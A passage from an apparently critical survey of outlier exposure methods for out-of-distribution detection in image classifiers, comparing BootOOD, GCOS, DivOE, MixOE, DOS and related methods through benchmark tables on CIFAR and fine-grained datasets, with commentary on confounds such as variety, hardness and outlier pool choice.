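Wang and colleagues first train on ID data alone until neural collapse sets in, which takes about 70 epochs on CIFAR-10. They then add a small network, discarded after training, that pushes the outliers onto one of several shells inside the ID radius, and they penalize outliers that point in the same direction as any class. The loss follows the geometric argument only loosely. The published training procedure removes the shrinkage by rescaling each mixture to length one before it computes the radius loss, and it picks the target shell at random regardless of λ.

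On CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD test sets, the results depend heavily on the score:

| Training | Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Maximum softmax probability | 87.68% | 53.54% |
| BootOOD | Maximum softmax probability | 89.17% | 62.32% |
| BootOOD | Length of the feature vector | 92.40% | 31.34% |

With the score held fixed, the synthetic outliers raise AUROC by 1.5 points but make FPR95 almost 9 points worse. The large improvement appears only when the score is changed to feature length. This change is legitimate because feature length is the natural score for a method that trains on radii, but a comparison with a normally trained network using the same score is missing. Outlier exposure with real outliers did better than the synthetic outliers with either score, reaching an AUROC of 94.14% and an FPR95 of 19.65%.

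On CIFAR-100, scoring by feature length gave an AUROC of 43.09%, which is below chance. Wang and colleagues therefore switched to the entropy of the softmax output, which gave 83.09%, compared with 81.56% for the best normally trained detector in their main comparison. They also plot the feature lengths for CIFAR-100 and describe the ID features as longer than the OOD features, with only a narrow overlap. That description is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 43%, and the discrepancy casts doubt on their explanation of why the method works.

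The ablations on CIFAR-100 still support the radius loss. Removing it lowered AUROC by 4.2% and raised FPR95 by 5.3% relative to the full method. Skipping the initial training on ID data lowered AUROC by 2.6% and raised FPR95 by 9.7%, whereas dropping the penalty on direction changed both by at most 1%. These tests vary the loss and the training schedule but not the position of the outliers, which could be varied by restricting λ to values near 1/2, or near 0 and 1.

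In a remark about future work, Wang and colleagues report that they also built outliers by shuffling the entries of feature vectors, which destroys their resemblance to any pair of classes. These outliers tended to help more with far-OOD than with near-OOD images. The paper gives no figures, but the pattern suggests that an outlier's position affects which OOD images a detector learns to detect.

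### A shell around each class

Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis (GCOS), by Karzanov and Detyniecki, is designed to generate outliers at the ID-OOD boundary rather than in the space between classes. It searches for this boundary in directions where the features of a class hardly vary.

For each class, principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions $v_i$ and the variance $\lambda_i$ of the features along each. GCOS sets aside the directions that account for 90% of the variance and uses the remaining ones. An outlier is the class mean μ plus a multiple of one such direction, $z = \mu + \alpha v_j$. To choose α, the method measures how unusual a feature is by its squared Mahalanobis distance, which counts each deviation in units of that direction's own spread:

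$$S(z) = \sum_i \frac{\left((z - \mu)^\top v_i\right)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

The method computes S for held-out ID images, then searches for values of α that place the outlier's S between the 95th and 99th percentiles of those values. This range forms a shell around the class, where outliers should be neither trivial to detect nor indistinguishable from ID data.

The shell is farther from the data than the percentiles suggest. If the network's 128 features were Gaussian, S would average 128 on ID data, and the two percentiles would be about 155 and 168. An outlier along a single direction has $S = \alpha^2/\lambda_j$, so it would lie 12.5 to 13 standard deviations from the mean in that direction, whereas an ordinary ID feature vector reaches the same total through many small deviations.

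Training adds a loss that is zero once outliers score as stranger than ID features by a margin. The margin adapts to the spread of the ID scores in each batch. Karzanov and Detyniecki tested GCOS on four tasks that they call near-OOD. In two of them, the OOD images show the known objects in an altered form: digits in the wrong colour and industrial products with defects. The other two use unseen dog breeds and unseen eye diseases. The figures below are AUROC:

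| Task | No outliers | VOS | GCOS, main result | GCOS, mean of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 85.60% | 94.71% | 99.50% | 92.90% |
| Dog breeds | 88.35% | 99.25% | 99.55% | 97.39% |
| Industrial products | 94.86% | 80.37% | 95.61% | 98.71% |
| Retinal images | 69.74% | 70.52% | 79.23% | 76.60% |
| Mean | 84.64% | 86.21% | 93.47% | 91.40% |

The five-run means are more reliable, and GCOS still outperforms normal training on all four tasks by that measure. It does less well against other generators. Its five-run mean is lower than the result for VOS on coloured digits and dog breeds, and its overall mean of 91.40% is slightly below the 91.97% of NCIS, an extension of Dream-OOD that GCOS beats in the main results.

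The table compares whole methods, which differ in their losses as well as their outliers. For CIFAR, Karzanov and Detyniecki also trained a network on Gaussian outliers and another on GCOS outliers with the same logistic loss. The near-OOD set is the other CIFAR dataset, and the means also include three far-OOD sets:

| ID data | Outliers | Loss | Near-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR95 |
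|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian | Logistic | 87.08% | 49.0% | 90.77% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | GCOS | Logistic | 83.63% | 56.5% | 88.28% | 41.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | GCOS | Margin | 82.48% | 72.5% | 90.77% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian | Logistic | 76.47% | 80.0% | 80.76% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | GCOS | Logistic | 76.13% | 83.5% | 80.84% | 67.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | GCOS | Margin | 72.53% | 89.5% | 78.47% | 72.5% |

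With the logistic loss, GCOS and Gaussian outliers give almost the same results on CIFAR-100, except that GCOS has a somewhat higher near-OOD FPR95. On CIFAR-10, the Gaussian outliers are better throughout. GCOS's own margin loss worsens near-OOD detection further on both datasets.

A projection of the features onto a plane suggests a possible reason. The Gaussian outliers surround each cluster, and some fall between neighbouring classes, while the GCOS outliers lie on the outer sides of the clusters and leave the space between classes empty. CIFAR-100 images that resemble two CIFAR-10 classes may well fall in that space. The projection came from a different task, though, so this explanation is a guess until someone measures where the near-OOD features fall.

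## Experiments that move collected outliers towards the boundary

Besides selecting outliers from a pool or generating them, researchers can alter real outliers until they are harder for the detector to recognize. Small pixel changes rarely turn an outlier into a member of a training class, but blending it with an in-distribution image can.

### How DivOE alters an outlier

DivOE, the method of Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, alternates between changing images and training the network. The inner step holds the network fixed and moves the outlier x in the direction that raises its uniform-target loss:

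$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L_{\text{out}}(x^{(t)})\right)\right)$$

In each of five steps, DivOE moves every pixel value up or down by α, in whichever direction makes the network more confident. The operation $\Pi_\epsilon$ then pulls any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to within ε. With the default ε of 0.05, a value of 0.40 can end anywhere between 0.35 and 0.45. BOOD moves feature vectors in much the same way but starts from ID data.

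The outer step trains the network on ID images and on a batch of outliers, of which DivOE has altered a share r, by default one half:

$$\text{label loss} + \lambda\left(\text{mean } L_{\text{out}} \text{ of unaltered outliers} + \text{mean } L_{\text{out}} \text{ of altered outliers}\right)$$

The formula averages the two groups separately, so the outliers together have twice the weight they have in ordinary outlier exposure with the same λ. In a comparison, the two methods may therefore differ in the strength of the outlier loss as well as in the outliers.

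### DivOE against unaltered outliers

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned networks for ten epochs with Tiny ImageNet as the outlier pool and tested them on five far-OOD sets. Altering the outliers lowered FPR95, counted on OOD images, from 13.76% to 11.66% on CIFAR-10 and from 27.67% to 24.80% on CIFAR-100. Standard deviations between runs were at most 0.51 points. On ImageNet, with a larger pool, FPR95 fell from 61.94% to 60.12%. Adding the inner step to NTOM or POEM lowered their FPR95 on the CIFAR datasets by 1.4 to 2.6 points, so altering outliers can improve on mining alone.

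But nearly all of the improvement on the CIFAR datasets comes from one test set. These figures are from a separate set of results with the same settings:

| Test set | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, DivOE | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, DivOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 21.88% | 11.85% | 54.31% | 33.56% |
| Places365 | 45.22% | 43.34% | 77.18% | 75.14% |
| LSUN, cropped | 1.02% | 3.21% | 4.84% | 12.50% |
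| LSUN, resized | 0.00% | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| iSUN | 0.00% | 0.02% | 0.09% | 0.20% |

Without Textures, the mean stays at about 11.6% on CIFAR-10 and rises from 20.5% to 22.0% on CIFAR-100. Zhu and colleagues interpret the gains on Textures and Places365 as a sign that the altered outliers better represent OOD images close to the ID data. That is doubtful for Textures, whose close-ups of surfaces look nothing like CIFAR's animals and vehicles. DivOE may help on Textures because the fine pixel patterns it adds resemble textures. A near-OOD test set would have been more informative, but the five test sets don't include one.

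### How far to move, and how many

Zhu and colleagues also varied ε and the share of outliers they altered. The table gives mean FPR95 on the same five sets:

| ε | Share altered | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 13.62% | 27.29% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 12.93% | 24.57% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 12.26% | 29.06% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 11.58% | 30.52% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 11.76% | 23.54% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 11.69% | 24.29% |
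| 0.05 | 100% | 22.05% | 43.21% |
| 0.125 | 10% | 12.42% | 24.77% |
| 0.125 | 50% | 12.05% | 24.94% |
| 0.125 | 100% | 25.66% | 49.69% |

Altering every outlier by a large amount is much worse than altering none. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 on the cropped LSUN images rises from 4.84% with unaltered outliers to 60.99% when all are altered with ε = 0.05. This fits the earlier argument that easy outliers keep the network's confidence low in their region. The network might also learn to recognise the added pixel pattern instead of the outlier's content, as happened when Hendrycks and colleagues used noise-distorted images. Including unaltered outliers in the batch would guard against both problems.

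To measure how far the outliers had moved, Zhu and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of images that is zero when their distributions match. It grew from 0.0155 at ε = 0.01 to 0.0208 at 0.05 and 0.0286 at 0.15. The outlier loss increased by 10.8, 18.8 and 19.0 at these values. Raising ε above 0.05 therefore moved the images further but made them barely any harder, which may be why it brings no further benefit.

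These loss increases also show that DivOE pushes outliers past the ID-OOD boundary. For the uniform-target loss to rise by 18.8, the largest logit must exceed the average logit by at least that much, which usually means a top probability of almost 100%. Such an outlier has a score deep inside the region that the detector accepts, even though a person would still recognise the original image. An inner step that stopped at the detection threshold would be a better test of boundary outliers.

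### MixOE: blending outliers with ID images

Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, move outliers towards the ID data by mixing in actual ID images. Their method, MixOE, draws a random mixing weight λ between 0 and 1 and combines an ID image with an outlier:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_{\text{in}} + (1-\lambda)x_{\text{out}}, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_{\text{in}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{U}$$

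Here $y_{\text{in}}$ puts all its probability on the correct class and $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform target. The target confidence is therefore $\lambda + (1-\lambda)/K$, which falls steadily as the blend contains less of the ID image. A second version pastes a patch of one image into the other instead of averaging their pixels.

Suppose MixOE trains a classifier for 200 bird species on a mix of two photographs, one of a sparrow from a known species and one of a bridge as the outlier, with λ = 0.7. A pixel with a value of 0.8 in the sparrow image and 0.3 in the bridge image becomes 0.65. The target is 0.7015 for the sparrow and 0.0015 for each of the other 199 species. If the network gives the sparrow a probability of 0.95, the gradient on that logit is 0.95 − 0.7015, or about 0.25. A uniform target would make the gradient 0.945 and train the network to give the sparrow no more probability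 than any other species, even though the bird is still plainly visible. If the network gives the sparrow a probability of only 0.40, MixOE raises it.

Wan and colleagues' softened targets also keep some probability on related classes, but they come from the network's own output, which may be wrong. MixOE computes its targets from a known label and a known mixing weight.

### Coarse and fine OOD images

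Zhang and colleagues designed MixOE for fine-grained tasks, where the classes are aircraft models, car models, butterfly species or bird species. For each dataset, they held out some classes as fine OOD images and used the other three datasets as coarse ones. The outliers were web photographs, from which they had removed about 491,000 related to any of the four subjects.

The table gives detection rates at 95% ID acceptance, averaged over three choices of held-out classes. MixOE here is the patch version, and "ID blends" applies the same patching to pairs of ID images, without any outliers.

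| ID data | OOD images | No outliers | Unaltered outliers | ID blends | MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Coarse | 71.2% | 98.8% | 67.1% | 99.3% |
| Aircraft | Fine | 21.4% | 20.1% | 24.9% | 29.5% |
| Cars | Coarse | 87.4% | 99.9% | 75.3% | 99.9% |
| Cars | Fine | 56.1% | 52.5% | 65.2% | 68.9% |
| Butterflies | Coarse | 88.5% | 93.4% | 85.6% | 93.9% |
| Butterflies | Fine | 32.8% | 31.0% | 35.2% | 40.2% |
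| Birds | Coarse | 68.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% | 91.9% |
| Birds | Fine | 22.4% | 21.4% | 24.7% | 26.7% |

Training on unaltered outliers greatly improves coarse detection but slightly worsens fine detection on all four datasets. Mining the hardest outliers didn't improve fine detection either, probably because the filtered pool contained almost nothing close to the training classes. MixOE improves fine detection on every dataset, by 4 to 13 points compared with training without outliers, though it still misses most new aircraft, butterflies and birds. For birds, its coarse detection is also 6 points lower than with unaltered outliers.

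A projection of the network's features suggests why. The unaltered outliers surrounded the coarse OOD images but missed much of the area near the ID clusters, where many of the fine OOD images lay. The blends covered both areas.

Even so, ID blends alone account for about half of MixOE's average gain on fine images. They contain no outliers, so part of MixOE's benefit comes from training on mixed images with soft labels. The other half could come from the position of the ID-outlier blends or from their targets. The highest class probability in those targets can fall to 1/K, whereas a blend of two ID images has a target of at least 50% on one class. Training on MixOE's blends with several targets would help separate these two explanations.

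### Adversarial Outlier Exposure

In 2025, Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, proposed a simpler version of the inner step. It has the same initials as the method of Wan and colleagues but is unrelated to it. High energy marks an image as OOD, so the method takes a single step that lowers the outlier's energy:

$$\hat{x} = x - \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x E(x))$$

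The network then trains on the altered outliers with the usual uniform target. Unlike DivOE, the method alters every outlier. The starting outliers were about 10,000 images from a GAN trained on the ID data, so the experiments don't show how well the method works on collected photographs.

Botschen and colleagues compared the altered outliers with unaltered ones and with outliers to which they had added random noise. These are mean FPR95 values over eight test sets, with ε = 0.5; the paper does not specify which group of images the errors come from:

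| Training | CIFAR-10, softmax score | CIFAR-10, energy score | CIFAR-100, softmax score | CIFAR-100, energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 33.1% | 43.7% | 54.2% | 47.5% |
| Unaltered outliers | 21.2% | 28.9% | 48.8% | 42.4% |
| Outliers with random noise | 17.4% | 16.3% | 43.5% | 31.2% |
| Outliers with lowered energy | 16.9% | 16.0% | 42.0% | 24.7% |

With the energy score, the method lowers FPR95 by 12.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.7 on CIFAR-100 compared with unaltered outliers. Random noise alone lowers it by 12.6 and 11.2 points, so the direction of the change adds much only on CIFAR-100.

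Two of the eight test sets are pure noise, which training on noisy outliers should make easier to detect, so the averages may overstate how much random noise helps with photographs. The random noise is also somewhat larger than the energy step it is compared with. The paper defines the noise as having variance ε, so it typically changes each pixel value by about 0.7, compared with 0.5 for the energy step.

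Botschen and colleagues also varied ε from 0 to 1. As ε increased, detection improved, levelled off and then declined slightly. A stronger, multi-step attack consistently gave worse results than the single-step one, although the paper gives no figures for it. Making outliers as hard as possible therefore did not give the best detection here.

### Nearness or variety

An altered outlier is both harder than the original and different from it, so either property could explain the gains. The most direct test is to change the direction of the alteration while keeping its other settings fixed. Zhu and colleagues did this in DivOE, moving outliers to lower the loss, at random, or to raise it:

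| Change to half the outliers | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.76% | 27.67% |
| Towards lower loss (easier) | 13.20% | 27.36% |
| Random noise | 13.19% | 26.16% |
| Towards higher loss (harder) | 11.66% | 24.80% |

Random noise gives about a quarter of the full gain on CIFAR-10 and half on CIFAR-100. The rest depends on moving the outliers towards higher loss. The three altered versions share the same loss formula, so the doubled outlier weight can't explain the differences between them. This is good evidence that hardness matters, though it accounts for an improvement of only about 1.5 points.

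DivOE's results with different starting pools further support the benefit of harder outliers. With 5,000 randomly chosen outliers, DivOE lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 15.16% to 14.41%. When Zhu and colleagues instead used the 5,000 that a POEM-style score ranked as least informative, DivOE lowered FPR95 from 31.28% to 20.96%, a reduction more than ten times as large. These easier outliers are probably also less varied than a random sample, so added variety may explain part of the larger reduction.

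Zhu and colleagues attribute DivOE's gains to the variety of the outliers as well as their hardness. To measure variety, they split the outliers in two and compute the maximum mean discrepancy between the halves. For CIFAR-100, DivOE raises this from 0.059 to 0.113. But the discrepancy between two random halves of any large set should be small, however varied the set is. If the split puts more altered outliers in one half, the measure reflects how far they have moved rather than how varied they are.

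MixOE has also been tested with different spreads of mixing weights. Zhang and colleagues draw the weight λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution, whose mean is one half for every α. When α is 0.3, more than half of the blends take at least 90% of their content from one image. When α is 10, most blends are close to an even mixture. Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained MixOE at six values of α on birds, aircraft and butterflies. FPR95 was lowest at α = 0.3 for all three (1.6%, 1.0% and 1.3%) and rose to 8.1%, 3.3% and 4.3% at α = 10. Blends at a range of distances from the ID data thus worked better than blends concentrated in the middle. The AUROC values in this study were all close to 99%, far above those of Zhang and colleagues on held-out classes, so the test was probably much easier and only the trend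 is comparable.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (Yao, Han and colleagues, 2024) adds variety without any ID content by blending outliers with each other. Its theorem relies on the fact that any detector that is right on a larger set of outliers is also right on every subset of it. Adding new kinds of outlier therefore cannot raise the theorem's upper limit on the error, though it need not lower the error itself. The paper reports FPR95 reductions of 24.4% on CIFAR-10 and 43.8% on CIFAR-100 relative to earlier methods. However, the method also adjusts the blending to avoid outliers that the network already detects, so this result, too, does not separate the effect of variety from that of hardness.

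### When an altered outlier contains ID content

Zhu and colleagues found that DivOE's small pixel changes leave the subject of an image recognisable even at ε = 0.15, so a uniform target remains reasonable for the altered image. They also note that if an outlier starts too far from the ID data, small changes may not bring it close enough to help.

MixOE moves outliers into the ID region. At λ = 0.95, the blend of sparrow and bridge is a slightly faded sparrow. A uniform target would train the network to reject it, just as mining trains the network to reject ID images hidden among the outliers. MixOE avoids this by setting the target probability for sparrow to about 95%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such blends serve as extra training data for the known classes, but Shinohara and colleagues warn that ambiguous blends can blur the boundary between ID and OOD data. In tests by Zhu and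 colleagues, MixOE did worse than unaltered outliers on CIFAR-100, so it may suit fine-grained tasks better than others.

Conflicting targets can harm performance far more. When Zhang and colleagues combined ID blends with unaltered outliers, the two kinds of image overlapped in the network's feature space. The blends had targets split between two classes, while the outliers had uniform ones, so the network had to give different outputs for nearly identical features. Classification accuracy fell by up to 10%. Detection rates fell below those of a network trained without outliers, by up to 10% on coarse images and 20% on fine ones.

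## Experiments that change the outlier set or the test set

Altering an outlier changes its distance from the ID data, but it also adds new pixel patterns and variety. A more direct test is to swap the whole outlier set while keeping the network, loss and test images the same. This isolates the effect of distance only if the sets differ in little else, which is rare for real image collections. Whether an outlier set looks good or bad can also depend on the test images.

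### Four outlier sets for the same classifier

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained CIFAR-100 classifiers without outliers or with outliers from SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10, or a set of generated near-distribution images. They used the uniform target each time and used Tiny ImageNet only for testing.

The generated images come from a GAN with two extra terms in its objective. One rewards images that look like the ID data, and the other rewards images on which an ensemble of six different classifiers disagrees. The measure of disagreement is the mutual information

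$$\text{MI}(x) = H\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(\cdot \mid x)\right] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H\bigl[p_t(\cdot \mid x)\bigr]$$

where $p_t$ is the softmax output of network t and H is the entropy, which is zero for a certain prediction and highest for an even one. Suppose one of two networks is certain that an image shows a cat and the other is certain that it shows a dog. Their individual entropies are zero, but their average output is an even split, so MI is log 2, or about 0.69. If both networks give cat and dog 50% each, MI is zero. An ordinary ambiguous photograph on the class boundary therefore scores low.

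For CIFAR-100, Mukhoti and colleagues kept images with an MI between 0.4 and 0.8, to exclude images that were probably ID and images too unlike the data. The images they generated from ImageNet contain patches of the original classes in an odd order, so they look familiar but show no recognisable object.

The table gives AUROC on each test set, and the generated images also serve as one of the test sets:

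| Network | Outliers | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Generated | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 80.97% | 78.98% | 56.38% | 79.52% |
| ResNet-50 | SVHN | – | 79.95% | 60.45% | 80.02% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 82.97% | – | 62.60% | 83.11% |
| ResNet-50 | Generated | 87.02% | 81.65% | – | 84.40% |
| Wide-ResNet | None | 81.46% | 80.54% | 62.69% | 81.84% |
| Wide-ResNet | SVHN | – | 82.97% | 64.44% | 82.77% |
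| Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 84.45% | – | 64.52% | 82.98% |
| Wide-ResNet | Generated | 87.23% | 84.31% | – | 85.63% |

On Tiny ImageNet, AUROC is higher for both networks when the outliers are nearer. The generated images give the largest gain, 4.9 points for the ResNet-50 and 3.8 for the Wide-ResNet. The order of the other two sets is less certain, because CIFAR-10 beats SVHN by only 0.2 points for the Wide-ResNet and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between runs.

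The loss and the training schedule are the same in every row with outliers, so the differences between those rows come from the outlier sets. But the nearer sets are also more varied. SVHN shows only digits, CIFAR-10 shows ten kinds of object, and the generated images draw on all 100 training classes. Mukhoti and colleagues also pooled images from GANs trained with different weights on the disagreement term, which probably adds more variety. The ensemble that filtered the images included a ResNet-50 and a Wide-ResNet, so the generated outliers were hard for the same kinds of network that were tested. The experiment is good evidence that this set of near-distribution outliers works better than the other two, but it can't separate the effect of nearness from the effects of variety and hardness.

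### Did CIFAR-10 outliers help before?

Hendrycks and colleagues reported that CIFAR-10 outliers hardly improved a CIFAR-100 classifier, whereas the ResNet-50 above gained 3.6 points from them. These results may conflict less than they seem to. Hendrycks and colleagues give no figure for the CIFAR-10 test, but random web images raised their classifier's mean AUROC by 14.8 points. By comparison, the ResNet-50's gain is small, and the Wide-ResNet's gain of 1.1 points is hardly an improvement.

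The experiments also differ in ways that favour the more recent result. Mukhoti and colleagues trained with outliers for all 350 epochs, while Hendrycks and colleagues mostly fine-tuned finished networks for ten. Longer exposure had already helped in the original experiments with web images. Tiny ImageNet consists of photographs of objects, much like CIFAR-10, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues usually average over eight test sets that include pixel noise, coloured blobs and textures. Ten classes of animals and vehicles offer little information about such images. Testing the 2022 networks on those eight sets would show how much of the difference is real.

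### The number of outlier classes

Hendrycks and colleagues measured the effect of outlier diversity by training a CIFAR-10 classifier on outliers from a growing number of CIFAR-100 classes. They report AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD, and AUPR averages it over thresholds that catch few or many of the OOD images. With one OOD image for every five ID images, a random detector would score about 17%.

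| Outliers for the CIFAR-10 classifier | Mean AUPR |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 78.5% |
| 30 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.1% |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.3% |
| Random web images | 90.5% |

The first and last rows come from the main experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues, so their settings may differ slightly from those of the middle three rows. Adding CIFAR-100 classes beyond the first 50 barely helped.

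All CIFAR-100 classes are fairly close to CIFAR-10, so these results show the effect of making near-distribution outliers more varied. Increasing the number of outlier classes from 10 to 30 improves the average by 6.6 points, but going from 30 to 50 adds only 0.2. Training on the web images, most of which resemble CIFAR-10 less, still does about five points better than training on 50 CIFAR-100 classes. Once the outliers include a few dozen near classes, variety seems to matter more than nearness for an average that consists mainly of far-OOD images.

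CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so if the experiment used all of them, the number of outliers grew from 5,000 to 25,000 along with the number of classes. Quantity alone is unlikely to explain the result, though. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images in ten classes, but using them as outliers hardly helped the CIFAR-100 classifier, while outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's AUPR by 19 points. A classifier with 100 classes has a much longer decision boundary, so outliers from ten classes may lie near only a small part of it.

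### The same selection methods on two pools

If variety matters this much, the value of choosing hard outliers should depend on the pool. Jiang and colleagues compared random selection, NTOM (the hardest outliers), POEM (outliers near the estimated ID-OOD boundary) and DOS (hard outliers from different clusters) on two pools. ImageNet-RC, with about 1.28 million images, is more than four times as large as TI-300K. The ID data are CIFAR-100, and the figures are mean FPR95 over the six usual far-OOD sets:

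| Selection | Loss | TI-300K | ImageNet-RC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Uniform target | 47.1% | 10.0% |
| Random | Energy | 37.7% | 9.4% |
| POEM | Energy | 55.7% | 6.9% |
| Random | Reject class | 39.9% | 7.6% |
| NTOM | Reject class | 50.2% | 8.0% |
| DOS | Reject class | 24.4% | 3.2% |

Replacing TI-300K with ImageNet-RC as the outlier pool lowers FPR95 by 21 to 49 points, whereas the methods on ImageNet-RC differ by less than seven points. Random outliers from ImageNet-RC give much better results than the best selection from TI-300K. With the same energy loss, POEM is 18 points worse than random selection on TI-300K and 2.5 points better on ImageNet-RC. NTOM is 10 points worse than random selection on TI-300K and about equal to it on ImageNet-RC. Only DOS does better than random selection on both pools.

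The rows for SOFL, ACET and CCU in the same comparison can't serve as controls for either outlier pool, because they don't match the results that Chen and colleagues reported with ImageNet-RC. They make ImageNet-RC look much less useful. SOFL, which trains several reject classes on random outliers, is listed with an FPR95 of 43.4%, but Chen and colleagues found 20.95% with ImageNet-RC. They reported exactly 43.4% with 80 Million Tiny Images as the pool, and the listed results on all six test sets also match that experiment. ACET and CCU have the same problem. They are listed at 50.9% and 43.0%, while Chen and colleagues found 19.79% and 19.44% with ImageNet-RC. The random reject-class row above is the right comparison for NTOM and DOS.

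TI-300K and ImageNet-RC differ in content as well as size. A separate test by Jiang and colleagues varies the size of a single pool. The ID data are ten ImageNet classes and the pool is the other 990, of which training used between a quarter and all of the images:

| Selection | 25% of the pool | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform target | 26.1% | 24.2% | 22.2% | 23.8% |
| NTOM | 66.2% | 60.6% | 56.0% | 52.6% |
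| DOS | 22.0% | 21.6% | 21.0% | 20.7% |

NTOM's FPR95 improves by almost 14 points with the larger pool, while the other two methods improve little. This supports the idea that selecting only for hardness requires many candidates. But pool size is not NTOM's only problem. Even with the full pool, which is about as large as ImageNet-RC, its FPR95 is more than twice that of random selection. Random selection with the reject class would be a closer control at each size, but three of its four published values duplicate other numbers in the same table, so they may be copying errors.

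### Which test sets produce the averages

The six far-OOD sets do not contribute equally to the differences between methods. These are the FPR95 values of the three methods that share the reject-class loss:

| Test set | Random, TI-300K | NTOM, TI-300K | DOS, TI-300K | Random, ImageNet-RC | NTOM, ImageNet-RC | DOS, ImageNet-RC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 27.8% | 28.4% | 13.1% | 14.5% | 12.8% | 4.0% |
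| Textures | 47.7% | 52.5% | 34.9% | 6.5% | 5.6% | 2.3% |
| Places365 | 54.9% | 60.9% | 59.6% | 23.9% | 29.1% | 12.7% |
| LSUN, cropped | 28.5% | 36.5% | 20.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| LSUN, resized | 38.1% | 59.9% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| iSUN | 42.2% | 62.7% | 10.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

With TI-300K as the outlier set, two thirds of DOS's lead over random selection comes from resized LSUN and iSUN, as does about the same share of NTOM's deficit. On Places365, DOS is almost five points worse than random selection. One LSUN set contains small patches cut from photographs, and the other contains whole photographs shrunk to 32×32. DOS performs better on the shrunk images than on the cropped ones, while random selection and NTOM perform worse on them. Much of the average may therefore reflect sensitivity to image processing and framing rather than to unfamiliar objects.

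ATOM's gain on CIFAR-100, which seemed too large for outliers that were easier than average, follows the same pattern. Chen and colleagues found that, compared with ordinary outlier exposure on Tiny Images, ATOM raised AUROC from 84.35% to 96.94% on resized LSUN and from 81.51% to 96.62% on iSUN. These two of the six test sets account for more than nine tenths of the average gain. On cropped LSUN and Places365, AUROC fell slightly. ATOM also changes the loss and adds adversarial training, so the selected outliers may not be the cause of the gain.

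With ImageNet-RC, every method in the table detects nearly all the images from both LSUN sets and iSUN. The methods differ mainly on SVHN, Textures and Places365. NTOM does slightly better than random selection on SVHN and Textures but five points worse on Places365, and these differences offset each other in its average.

ImageNet-RC may have the advantage because, unlike TI-300K, it comes from a different source than CIFAR. The network could therefore learn traces of how each collection was processed instead of differences in content, and the scene sets may share some of those traces. Nobody has tested this on these pools. Resizing CIFAR, the outliers and the test images with the same procedure would show how much of the gain remains.

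### A better pool or better selection

Chen and colleagues made a similar switch, from 80 Million Tiny Images to ImageNet-RC. It improved every method in the table below on CIFAR-100 and worsened every one on CIFAR-10:

| Method | CIFAR-10, Tiny Images | CIFAR-10, ImageNet-RC | CIFAR-100, Tiny Images | CIFAR-100, ImageNet-RC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 3.66% | 9.70% | 49.21% | 18.52% |
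| SOFL | 2.78% | 6.96% | 43.36% | 20.95% |
| ATOM | 1.69% | 4.08% | 32.30% | 15.49% |

The best selection for ATOM also changes with the pool, from skipping some of the hardest outliers to using them all. Outlier exposure picks outliers at random from both pools, so its row is a cleaner comparison of the pools.

On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure with random outliers from ImageNet-RC scores almost 14 points higher than ATOM with mined outliers from Tiny Images. When both methods use ImageNet-RC instead of Tiny Images, ATOM's lead over outlier exposure shrinks from 17 points to 3. On CIFAR-10, the same change widens the lead from 2 points to 5.6, because outlier exposure's performance drops more than ATOM's. On both datasets, ATOM's lead is larger with the pool where random outliers perform worse. ATOM also differs from outlier exposure in its loss and training, so mining may not explain the whole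 lead.

It is unclear why the same pool helps one dataset and hurts the other. The difference in source can't explain it, since both CIFAR datasets come from Tiny Images. ImageNet contains some CIFAR classes, and many of its photographs would match broad CIFAR-10 classes such as "dog" and "bird". However, Chen and colleagues expected few complete objects to survive when they cut random 32×32 patches from 64×64 images. Mining the hardest outliers should also have worsened any problem caused by hidden ID images, but that setting worked best for CIFAR-10.

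Comparing the two papers also shows that results depend heavily on the training recipe. With CIFAR-100, ImageNet-RC and the same six test sets, outlier exposure has an FPR95 of 18.5% in Chen and colleagues' experiments and 10.0% in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. This gap is larger than any difference between selection methods on this pool.

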